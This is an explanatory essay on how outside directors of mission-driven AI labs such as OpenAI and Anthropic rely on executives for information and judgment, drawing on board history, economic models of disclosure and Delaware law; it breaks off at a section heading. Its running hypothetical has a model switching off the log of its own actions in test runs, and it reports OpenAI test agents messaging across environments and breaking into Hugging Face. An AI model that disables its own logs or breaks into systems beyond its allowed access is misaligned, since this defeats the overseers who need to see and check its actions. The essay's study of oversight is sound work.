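# How the boards of mission-driven AI labs depend on executives for information and technical judgment

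## Mission boards and how their directors learn about the company

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each asked a small group of outsiders to protect a public purpose while the company competes for customers and capital. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. Most of these outsiders have demanding jobs elsewhere. Their formal powers are large, including, at OpenAI, the power to dismiss the chief executive. But they learn most of what they know about products, safety tests and conflicts of interest from the executives they oversee, and many of them would struggle to interpret a technical result without help. How effective their powers are under those conditions has been disputed since November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed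 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within a week.

### What a board does

A board of directors holds final authority in a corporation. The directors choose the chief executive, set that person's pay and approve the largest decisions, such as a merger or a big sale of shares, but they leave managers to run the company. A typical board meets a handful of times a year and reads a bundle of papers before each meeting. Some directors may be executives of the company (insiders). Outside directors do not work for the company and normally serve part-time.

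In May 2026, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI about how nonprofits customarily govern themselves. He told the jury that a nonprofit's board does not manage the organisation but oversees its officers and employees to make sure they fulfil its mission, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. He emphasised the board's role in choosing and evaluating the chief executive, whom it may dismiss for failing to advance the mission. Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer at $1,500 an hour, and his opinions about OpenAI's conduct relied on facts they had asked him to assume, but his general account of a board's job is conventional.

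Microsoft's lawyer tried to discredit Schizer by pointing out that he knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about AI to say what a nonprofit board's responsibilities are. That is a fair answer from a governance expert, but a director deciding whether a test result justifies holding back a product needs to know what the result means or trust someone who does.

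Managers learn about a company by working in it. A chief executive can walk over to an engineer's desk, sit in on a review or notice that a team has gone quiet. An outside director mostly sees what managers have prepared for the board.

### What makes a mission board different

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and want, above all, their shares to rise in value. The board depends on executives for information too, and executives have fooled many boards. But the directors have some checks that bypass the chief executive: audited accounts, a share price if the company is listed, and investors with money at stake who complain when results are poor.

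A mission board is a board, or a body of trustees, whose legal or chartered task is to protect a company's stated public purpose. It may be the board of a nonprofit that controls a business, or a separate body with power over who sits on the company's board. Nobody publishes a quarterly figure for how far a company is benefiting humanity. A nonprofit also has no owners, as Schizer reminded the jury. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". They do not call the chair after a bad quarter, as owners might. Outsiders also rarely see the facts that matter most to such a mission, such as a failed safety test or a decision to shorten a review.

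Some companies mix the two models. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and OpenAI (2025) described it as a structure that requires the company to consider both shareholders' interests and the mission. How its directors weigh the two depends largely on who appoints them and on which decisions give the mission priority.

### From an engineer's test to a board meeting

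In a hypothetical case, an engineer testing a model three weeks before its planned launch finds that in 3 runs out of 100, the model switches off the log that records its actions. An outside director will hear of this through the usual channels only if the finding gets through six steps.

1. The engineer has to see that it matters. Three runs in a hundred could be a bug in the test. She may rerun it, which costs days, or file it as a glitch, in which case it goes no further. This step can fail with nobody hiding anything. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, a team at OpenAI noticed as early as May 2026 that AI agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages, and did not grasp the significance. In July, agents in OpenAI's tests broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

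2. Her manager has a dozen findings to report and a launch date to meet. In his weekly summary the result becomes "rare logging failures, fix under way". The words are accurate, but the number has gone, and so has the detail that the model did it.

3. An internal review group decides whether the finding bears on the release. At OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group has this kind of job: the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, makes the group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. A finding that falls below every threshold can stop here, quite properly under the rules.

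4. The chief executive and a few senior colleagues decide what the board needs to know. They may prefer to wait until they can present the problem together with its solution. They may also think, sincerely, that it is an operational matter. If the finding reflects badly on a decision of their own, they have a further reason to think so.

5. Someone writes the board paper. Directors need time to read, so the papers go out days ahead, and a result that arrives after the deadline waits for the next meeting or shrinks to a spoken remark. Our engineer's finding might get one line in a safety update, behind the budget.

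6. The directors meet. If the agenda gives safety twenty minutes, a director has to spot the line, suspect that it matters and ask about it. The person who answers is probably an executive, not the engineer. By then the model may already be on sale.

If an important finding gets through each of six steps nine times in ten, the board hears about 53 per cent of such findings (0.9⁶). The nine-in-ten figure is made up, and the steps are not independent, because people at every step take more care with an alarming result and a launch date puts pressure on all of them at once. The calculation only illustrates how a board can miss many important findings even when each person in the chain is fairly reliable.

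A board can be poorly informed even if nobody lies to it. Directors cannot read every test result, so someone must select and summarize what they see. Executives know the company best, but they are also the people whose work the board is judging. Directors can also learn about the company in other ways. An employee can write to a director, or a director can ask to speak to an engineer, though only after learning that there is something to ask about. A board can also include company insiders, as OpenAI's did.

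### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital. The nonprofit's board governed both. The board had nine members in 2022. Three of them, the investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd, left during 2023, and nobody replaced them before November.

Three of the six remaining directors were co-founders who worked at the company. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chair of the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three were outside directors. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

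OpenAI's directors had unusually wide formal powers. A majority of them could add or remove board members, and investors could not vote a director out. *Non-profit motives*, a press article published in the week after Altman's removal, described the board as answerable only to itself. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, it allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake, and it barred those who did from voting on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

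These rules guarded against directors who might have the wrong aims, but did much less to help directors who lacked information. McCauley, who had joined in November 2018, said in her testimony for the Musk trial that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built to resist pressure from investors. According to Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony, that structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. The three insiders on the board saw the company every day and could have told the other directors more. But two of them were the chief executive and the president, who worked alongside him, so a candid inside account of the chief executive would most likely have had to come from Sutskever.

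On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that a board review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the board's ability to do its job. The three outside directors needed one more vote for a majority, and Sutskever provided it. Brockman lost his position as chair. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, served as interim chief executive until 19 November. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, then held the post until 21 November, when Altman returned as chief executive. McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

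### The structure since October 2025

OpenAI's present structure includes a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that predates October 2025. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five of the company's technical and policy experts, including the heads of preparedness and of security. So the people who supplied the information also helped to assess it. That September, OpenAI rebuilt the SSC as an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it the authority to delay a launch until its safety concerns had been met, as Fortune (2024) reported. The change made the committee more independent, but it lost some expertise because the staff who understood the systems best were no longer members.

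The larger change came in October 2025, when OpenAI completed a restructuring that kept the nonprofit in control of the business. OpenAI had proposed in December 2024 that a new public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit turned to charitable work, but it revised the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to the nonprofit losing control. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake in the Group at 26 per cent when the deal closed, against roughly 27 per cent for Microsoft, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The Foundation controls the Group regardless of its stake, because it alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

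Delaware's conditions require the Group's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The SSC stays with the Foundation and can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. This power covers the findings that an internal review may properly filter out at step three of the invented case, so it is useful only if someone sends those findings to the committee anyway. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said publicly where "safety and security" ends, and a problem that managers classify as a product matter may never reach the people with the mission-only duty.

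The nonprofit has less control than it did under the old arrangement. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the nonprofit's earlier control as management-level and extending to the whole business. Its control now covers safety and security decisions and the choice of the Group's directors. Shareholders can now remove Group directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

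Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board. In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Kolter, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All but Kolter were also directors of the Group, whose meetings he attends as a non-voting observer. In July, two chief executives from finance, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The Foundation then appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and to the SSC, with observer status at the Group. He announced the move on 9 September (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). By that count the Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on the board they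 are supposed to control. Altman is the only executive among them.

OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. Not For Private Gain replies that the power to hire and fire Group directors means little if the people who hold it are loyal first to the Group. It also doubts that even conscientious directors can keep track of which duty they are acting under.

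Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so they don't have to ask what it has been told. But this overlap means that if the Group's executives leave something out, both boards miss it. Kolter and Christiano, who observe the same meetings, may miss it as well.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, itself a public benefit corporation, has a mission board that is separate from its board of directors. The trustees of this body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors, a share that Anthropic designed to grow into a majority. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors rather than by voting on whether to release a particular model. Unless the company briefs the trustees directly, they rely on directors to pass on a worrying test result, which adds a step at which it could be lost.

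## Dependence for facts and dependence for judgment

A bad test result may never get from Anthropic's directors to its trustees, or it may arrive as forty pages of tables and leave the trustees unable to tell whether it matters. A remedy for one problem can fail to help with the other, although people who write about boards tend to call both a lack of information.

Directors depend on executives for facts when they can learn that something happened only if an executive tells them. They depend on executives for judgment when they have the facts but need executives or staff to explain what the facts mean.

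### Three directors and one failed test

In the earlier hypothetical, an engineer's model switched off its own log in 3 runs out of 100. Suppose the board includes a lawyer, a banker and a professor of machine learning, and each of them learns of the result differently, or not at all.

If nobody tells the lawyer on the board about a test, she cannot know to ask about it, and a doctorate in computer science would not help her. Directors generally have a legal right to demand the company's records, but she would have to know which record to demand.

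The banker gets the engineer's full report but doesn't have the expertise to interpret it. He does not know whether three runs in a hundred is alarming or ordinary. A statistician would tell him that, with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. A safety researcher would want to know whether the model could detect that it was being tested. Neither point occurs to the banker, but unlike the lawyer, he can send the report to someone he trusts.

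The professor gets one line in a board paper, "rare logging failures, fix under way". She could have understood the full report in half an hour. Her training still helps a little, because she may find the phrase odd and ask whether the software crashed or the model caused the failures. If the line had read "all issues resolved", she would have had nothing to ask about.

The three cases differ in what would fix them. The professor needs the report, the banker needs an adviser who does not answer to the executives, and the lawyer needs someone to tell her that a report exists.

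The boundary between dependence for facts and dependence for judgment is a bit blurry. Calling 3 per cent "rare" is a judgment, and any summary short enough for a part-time director is full of such judgments presented as facts. So most boards depend on executives in both ways at once. The distinction is still useful, because a company can honestly say it gave its directors every document and yet leave them no better able to judge a launch.

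### Independence, time and power

A director who has the facts and understands them may still lack the independence to act on them. American listing rules mostly define independence as the absence of financial and family ties, and *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) describes evidence that this definition is too narrow. Two finance researchers, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim, found that formally independent directors did worse as monitors on several measures when they shared a background with the chief executive, such as military service, a home region or attending the same university in the same years. Independence also doesn't by itself keep directors informed. Tung notes that eleven of the fourteen directors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, were independent.

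Lack of time is a separate problem from lack of facts or judgment. A busy director may have the right report and the training to understand it, but never read it. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (Fich and Shivdasani, 2006) examined boards on which most of the outside directors held three or more directorships. Those companies were less profitable, and their chief executives' jobs depended less on performance. Where the board was independent but busy, the link between performance and dismissal looked the same as on boards dominated by insiders. These are associations, and struggling companies may attract a different sort of director. Still, it is plausible that busy directors monitor less well, and more time would fix some of that, though it would help the banker little and the lawyer not at all.

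A director who knows the facts, understands them and is willing to act also needs the power to act. An Anthropic trustee who had read and understood an alarming result would still have no direct vote on the model's release. OpenAI's board in 2023 was in nearly the opposite position. It could dismiss the chief executive, and did, while complaining that he had not been candid with it.

### Formal and real authority

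Economists have a standard account of how a board can hold all the power but make few of the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal holds formal authority and an agent works for her. Its first example of such a pair is a board of directors and its management.

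The board and the executive each try to find out what the available projects would bring them, and each learns either everything or nothing. If the board learns, it picks the project it likes best. If only the executive learns, he proposes his favourite and the board approves it, because an uninformed board that overruled him would be choosing without knowing what the alternatives would bring.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the board forms its own view on one decision in five and the executive knows the options nine times in ten. The board then makes the real choice in 20 per cent of cases and the executive makes it in 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8 per cent, nobody knows enough to propose anything. The executive makes most of the choices even though the board has formal authority over all of these decisions and nobody has deceived it.

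Overload and urgency both shift real authority to the executive. A board with too many matters to consider investigates each one less. When a product will soon be obsolete, delay does more harm, so the board checks briefly or not at all. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who wait for the papers before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. Directors are in a similar position when a model launch is a few days away.

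The board's passivity in this model depends on the assumption that even the executive's favourite project is, for the board, no worse than doing nothing. A safety committee exists for cases where that assumption is false. Aghion and Tirole deal with such cases in a footnote. If one of the possible projects would harm the board, and the executive holds evidence that the board can verify, the board can get that information from him by refusing to approve anything until he has ruled the harmful project out.

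OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and it can use that power to demand evidence from executives. But this works only with what economists call hard information, which the committee can check immediately and without effort or expense. Soft information is a bare recommendation. A report that is hard information to a professor on a board is close to soft information for a banker, who can demand the evidence but then has to ask an executive whether it is any good. Relying on executives for judgment therefore weakens the best tool a board has for reducing its dependence on them for facts.

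More supervision also has drawbacks in this account. An executive who expects the board to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. He may also stop volunteering information that would help the board investigate. In the model, he volunteers it only if the benefit he gets from the board's favourite project, as a share of what he would get from his own, is larger than his chance of knowing the options. If that share is 60 per cent and he knows the options 90 per cent of the time, he withholds the information.

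### A result the executive can hide

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a later paper in the same tradition, divides most theories of communication into those in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it, and those in which people can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. The first group fits dependence for facts quite well, and the second fits dependence for judgment quite well.

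Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. This was a puzzle because, as Dye (1986) pointed out in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, most theories of the time implied that managers who can make credible announcements should disclose everything. The withholding can be explained by assuming that the audience does not know whether the manager has anything to disclose.

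In a simple version for a board, a safety test produces a score between 0 (terrible) and 1 (excellent), with every score equally likely. The executive has a result with probability p. He can hide it but cannot falsify it, and he wants the board to think as well of the model as possible. If he has no result, he cannot prove that he has none.

He will hide low scores and show high ones, so there is some threshold x between them. When the board hears nothing, one of two things has happened. Either there is no result, which has probability 1 − p, and the board's best guess is the average score of ½. Or there is a result below x, which has probability p·x, and the best guess is x/2. Weighting the two guesses by their probabilities gives the board's estimate after silence:

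[(1 − p)·½ + p·x·(x/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p·x]

An executive whose score is exactly x must be indifferent between showing it, which makes the board's estimate x, and staying silent. Setting the expression above equal to x and multiplying out gives

p·x²/2 + (1 − p)·x − (1 − p)/2 = 0

and the positive solution is x = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that a result exists (p) | He hides scores below | Share of silences that conceal a result |
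|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | no silences |

At p = 0.5, an executive whose model scores 0.2 says nothing, and the board estimates the score at 0.41. The board makes the same estimate when an honest executive has no result, although it would estimate 0.5 if it did not suspect him of withholding one.

The bottom row shows the old full-disclosure result. Suppose the board knows for certain that someone ran the test, and the executive tries to hide any score below 0.4. The board then values silence at 0.2, so an executive with a score of 0.3 does better by showing it. The same reasoning applies to any lower threshold, until only a score of zero is left to hide.

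This is why a board learns more when it knows a test took place, even before it sees the result. The lawyer could not tell whether a report was missing or there was nothing to report. With a list of the tests due this quarter, she could treat each gap in the board papers as evidence. The middle rows are less reassuring, because as p rises, the scores that stay hidden are the worst ones, which a safety board most needs to see.

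Real boards differ from the model in several ways. An executive who is caught hiding a result may lose his job, which should make him hide less. But the model also assumes that directors are suspicious. If they take silence to mean that there is nothing to report, they keep guessing 0.5, and he can safely hide every score below 0.5 even when a result certainly exists. He may also be able to lower p by not running a test he fears. The ban on falsifying results also protects the board less than it seems to, because "rare logging failures" conceals most of what the engineer found without being false.

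The model also covers only deliberate concealment. If the engineer mistook the result for a glitch, the executive has nothing to hide, and he won't disclose the result however suspicious the board is.

### Advice the board cannot check

A board that has the full report may still ask the executive what it means. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker whose goals differ slightly from the listener's and whose claims the listener cannot verify.

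Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the executive knows this number. The board chooses how widely to release the model, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants the release to match the safety. For a model that is 0.6 safe, the board wants a release of 0.6 and the executive wants 0.7. This difference is the executive's bias, b = 0.1. Each side loses the square of the gap between the release it wanted and the one it got.

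A board cannot rely on exact reports from an executive who wants it to believe a figure slightly higher than the true one. If the board believed his numbers, he would report 0.7 when the truth was 0.6. The board would learn to subtract 0.1, he would add more, and soon the board would learn nothing from the numbers. Vague reports can remain credible because he could mislead the board only by exaggerating a lot, which he does not want to do.

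With b = 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two messages, say "hold back" and "go ahead", which divide the scale at 0.3. If the executive says "hold back", the board infers that safety lies between 0 and 0.3 and picks the middle, 0.15. If he says "go ahead", it picks 0.65, the middle of the rest of the scale. The dividing point is 0.3 because an executive with a model of exactly 0.3 would like a release of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so he does not care which message he sends. In general, the dividing point is ½ − 2b.

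Before the conversation, the board's uncertainty about the model's safety, measured as variance, is 1/12, or 0.083. Afterwards it is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. An adviser with a modest bias therefore removes a bit more than 60 per cent of the uncertainty, despite being able to say only "hold back" or "go ahead". "Hold back" is the more useful message because it narrows safety to a range of 0.3, while "go ahead" leaves a range of 0.7.

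The result is quite sensitive to the bias. At 0.05 the executive can send three distinct messages, and the remaining variance is 0.016. At 0.2 there are two again, but "hold back" covers only the bottom tenth of the scale and the variance is 0.061. At 0.25 or more he would say "go ahead" whatever he knew, so the board learns nothing from him and the variance is back at 0.083. These are best cases. There is always another equilibrium in which the board ignores the executive and he has no reason to say anything meaningful.

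The executive is also worse off because of this. With b = 0.1, his average loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.010 if he could commit to telling the truth. He can't, because once he knows the number he would rather misstate it slightly. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof that equilibria of this kind exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

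In this model, relying on executives causes problems only when their aims differ from the board's. With a bias of zero, a board that understood nothing could do well by following its executives' advice. So people who think a lab's managers share its mission have some reason to worry less about directors who cannot read a technical report. But the model also assumes that the board knows the exact size of the bias. Directors of an AI company would have to guess whether the chief executive's bias towards launching is 0.05 or 0.3, and the chief executive may not know either.

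Other departures from the model help the board. Real directors meet the same executives repeatedly, so they can compare last year's assurances with what happened. They can also ask a second adviser. Kartik (2003) notes in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* that people usually communicate through several channels at once, and that misreporting can hurt the sender in some of them. For example, an executive takes a greater risk by shading the truth in a signed certificate to the board than in a remark over dinner.

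### Why a strict board may hear less

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, argue that a chief executive's temptation to hide or shade information depends on the board. Directors both advise and monitor him, so if he tells them more, he gets better advice but also closer monitoring. Because an independent board is a tougher monitor, he may prefer to withhold information from it, and shareholders may do better with a friendlier board. The 2005 working paper states the argument's premises explicitly, and some are much safer than others.

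The paper starts from the largely uncontroversial assumption that chief executives value control. Monitoring here means that the board imposes its own choice of project. A chief executive may dislike this in itself, and it may also lower his standing with subordinates and future employers.

The next premise is that the executive likes advice because the directors know things he does not. This is the weakest premise for an AI lab. Directors who need an executive to explain a safety evaluation cannot give him much advice about it. They may well help him with regulators, lenders or a stock market listing, but he can get that help without mentioning a failed test. If their safety advice is worth nothing to him, a friendlier board gives him no positive reason to be candid about safety.

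Both jobs also go better when the board knows more. An informed board that takes over a decision picks the project that is best for shareholders, while an uninformed one has to guess, and even the chief executive gains a little from the better choice. But in the model an informed board also intervenes more often, whatever it has learned, even if the news is good. A real board that sees a string of clean results may well interfere less, which gives an executive with clean results a strong reason to show them.

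The board depends on the chief executive for what it knows about the company. Adams and Ferreira allow some chance that directors find out for themselves, and the larger that chance, the less the chief executive's silence matters. They set aside the option of punishing a chief executive who withholds information, because directors with little time may not know what information they need, and a chief executive may truly have none. In Dye's account, the same doubt about whether an executive has information protects one who stays silent. A list of tests that shows directors what information ought to exist therefore helps them spot gaps and also weakens the case for a friendly board.

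Finally, more independent boards find it easier to intervene. Together, these points imply a cut-off in board independence, below which the chief executive tells the board everything and above which he tells it nothing.

With a bias of 0.1 in the model, the strictest possible board takes a decision away from the chief executive about 1 per cent of the time if he withholds information and about 4 per cent if he shares it. He therefore withholds it only if he values being in charge more than roughly 33 times as much as the better advice he would get by sharing. The figure of 33 is only illustrative, because it comes from a cost function chosen for convenience. Even so, a strict board leads the chief executive to withhold information only if he also cares a great deal about control.

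Adams and Ferreira find that shareholders can sometimes do better with a fully independent board than with a friendly one, even if the chief executive tells the independent board nothing. This applies when he values control so highly that the board would have to give up most of its monitoring to get him to be candid, and when the board has a fair chance of learning things another way. For a company with a domineering founder, this is an argument for strict directors who have their own sources of information.

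They also look at two-tier systems, in which one board advises and another monitors. The chief executive can be open with his advisers if they do not tell the monitors what he says. The monitors hear less from him, but their strictness no longer deprives the company of advice, so they should be completely independent. OpenAI formally has two boards, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, so it lacks the separation this argument requires.

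Some evidence counts against treating a company's openness as fixed. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* examines companies that a change in regulation had pushed into having more independent boards. The gap between what insiders and outsiders knew changed at those companies, and the results suggest that companies can adjust their transparency to suit their boards. This evidence concerns openness to investors more than candour in the boardroom, so it weakens the theory only slightly.

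The bigger objection for a mission board is that the friendly board is judged by what is best for shareholders, who gain from the better advice and bear the losses from the weaker monitoring. If an AI company's directors miss a dangerous result, much of the harm may fall on people who own no shares.

### What happened when companies had to add outsiders

If outside directors are less effective because they know less, they should do more good at companies that are easy to understand from outside. This is hard to test because companies choose their directors, and a company may bring in outsiders because it is in trouble. In their survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest reading the results of many studies as reflecting both how directors are chosen and what they do once on the board.

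Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used a rule change to avoid much of this problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and stock exchange rules approved in 2003 required independent majorities on boards. Some companies already complied, while others had to add outsiders. The July 2007 draft covers 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005, and 36 per cent of the sample did not meet the Sarbanes-Oxley requirements in 2000.

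The three economists used stock analysts' forecasts to measure how hard it was for an outsider to learn about a company. They counted the analysts who made forecasts about the company, and measured how far the forecasts missed the actual earnings and how much the analysts disagreed. They treated few analysts, large errors and wide disagreement as signs that a company was hard to learn about.

Adding outsiders made no difference to performance on average, but that average combined two opposite effects. In the draft's estimates, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of outside directors went with a return on assets 1.6 percentage points higher where information was easy to get and 2.2 points lower where it was hard to get. Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets, was 11 per cent higher in the first case and 17.8 per cent lower in the second.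 The published paper reports the same pattern. It also finds that companies choose their boards as if they knew this, with the more opaque ones appointing fewer outsiders.

This is good evidence that outsiders' access to information matters, and it is better than most research on boards can offer. An AI lab's unreleased models and secret research surely make it one of the companies that outsiders find hard to learn about, but the findings support giving it fewer outside directors only if its goal is profit. A mission board that holds back a dangerous product also lowers the return on assets, so in these data it would look like a board that had failed.

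The analysts' forecasts also cannot show whether dependence for facts or dependence for judgment caused the harm. Analysts disagree about a company that hides its numbers, but also about one that publishes everything and sells something they do not understand. Directors of the first company need more facts, while those of the second need help interpreting the facts they have.

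## What the law requires executives to report and directors to ask

OpenAI Group, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware's statutes and courts determine most of what their directors may demand and what they must do. Directors have a legal right to almost any corporate information they want, but they are required to seek much less. Executives have a duty to bring them bad news, but that duty is hard to enforce.

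### The right to inspect records

Section 220(d) of the Delaware Code lets any director examine a corporation's "books and records, and other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to being a director. If the company refuses, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the company must prove the purpose is improper. Judges have interpreted this right broadly. Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records* describes a 2019 ruling in a suit by the founder of Papa John's, which held that directors have "virtually unfettered" inspection rights.

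Shareholders get much less. Amendments that Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025) summarize limit them mainly to core documents, such as the charter, board minutes and the materials that directors received when they made a decision. To get other specific records, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. So a shareholder who suspects that executives kept a failed test from the board will usually get only the papers the board saw, which would not mention the test.

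A director's right to information is useful only if she has some idea what to ask for, but even the lawyer in the earlier example could use it to get a list of the tests due this quarter. Informal messages are harder to get. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* uses a 2016 case to advise directors to ask for what they really need and not for "all communications", which might include everyday business exchanges. An engineer may well first mention a strange result in such an exchange. Directors rarely sue for information, which Morris James attributes to the right being almost unlimited. Another likely reason is that suing would more or less end a director's working relationship with the company's managers, and the model may be on sale before the judge rules.

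The right also extends to directors of nonprofits. *The 2010 Nonstock Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020) explains that the amendments introduced a "translator" provision, which is set out in the Delaware Code's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024). The provision changes "directors" to "members of the governing body", and section 220 is not on its list of exceptions, so the Foundation's directors can inspect the Foundation's records.

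OpenAI's engineers and test results are at OpenAI Group rather than the OpenAI Foundation. Section 220 gives shareholders some access to a subsidiary's records, but its subsection on directors has no such provision. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the Group, so they can inspect its records in that role. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, are machine-learning experts with the job of overseeing safety, but they have a weaker statutory claim to the Group's records than its directors do. Contractual access rights from 2025 fill some of the gap. Anthropic's trustees are not directors of the company either, so they too need access by agreement or through the narrower rights of a shareholder.

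California's rule is written more broadly. Section 6334 of its Corporations Code gives every director of a nonprofit an "absolute right" to inspect and copy records of every kind and to inspect the premises. The section covers nonprofits formed under California law, but OpenAI's was formed in Delaware. California's equivalent for business corporations also covers companies formed elsewhere with their main office in the state, which would include OpenAI Group. Delaware's courts might not accept that California's rule applies to a Delaware company. In a 2020 dispute over the e-cigarette maker Juul, the Court of Chancery held that Delaware law alone governed a shareholder's inspection rights, and it could well take the same view of a director's.

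### Relying on officers and experts

Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records and on what its officers and employees present to them, even if they cannot check it. They may also rely on outside experts, but only if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the expert was chosen with reasonable care.

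On a plain reading, those two conditions apply to outsiders, not the company's own officers. A director who brings in an independent statistician to check a safety report therefore has slightly more to prove than one who relies on the chief executive's assurance. The practical difference is probably small, since both directors must have acted in good faith. The same protection covers a nonprofit's directors unless its charter provides otherwise.

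Directors seldom need the reliance defense in section 141(e). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) lists their other protections, including insurance and the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors made a decision in good faith and on an informed basis. A company's charter can also free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code does not allow this for disloyalty or bad faith.

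California sets a stricter standard for directors of its nonprofits. Section 5231 of the Corporations Code protects directors who rely on others only if they make a reasonable inquiry when the circumstances indicate a need for one. A director who found the phrase "rare logging failures" odd and said nothing would have a weaker defense under that rule. But courts generally judge directors by the law of the state where their corporation was formed, so OpenAI's directors can expect to be judged under Delaware's more lenient rule.

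Section 141(e) protects the banker in the earlier example, who has the full report. It gives the lawyer little protection, because a director cannot rely on information that no one has presented. If a board receives no information, judges ask whether it made a proper attempt to get some.

### The oversight duty

Caremark, a health-care company, paid about $250 million in the 1990s after an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice the payments. In approving a settlement in 1996, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate system for reporting information to them. He also made clear that such a case would be hard to win. Kramer Levin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Caremark Claim to Proceed Against Boeing Directors* quotes what has since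 become the standard description of the doctrine: "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors breach the duty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. AmSouth's directors won because they had a reasonable system, even though it had not caught the problem.

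The court also classified these failures as breaches of loyalty, which a charter cannot excuse. But a plaintiff has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and gross negligence is not enough.

For more than a decade most such suits failed early. Then a maker of ice cream lost at the Supreme Court.

### Blue Bell and Boeing

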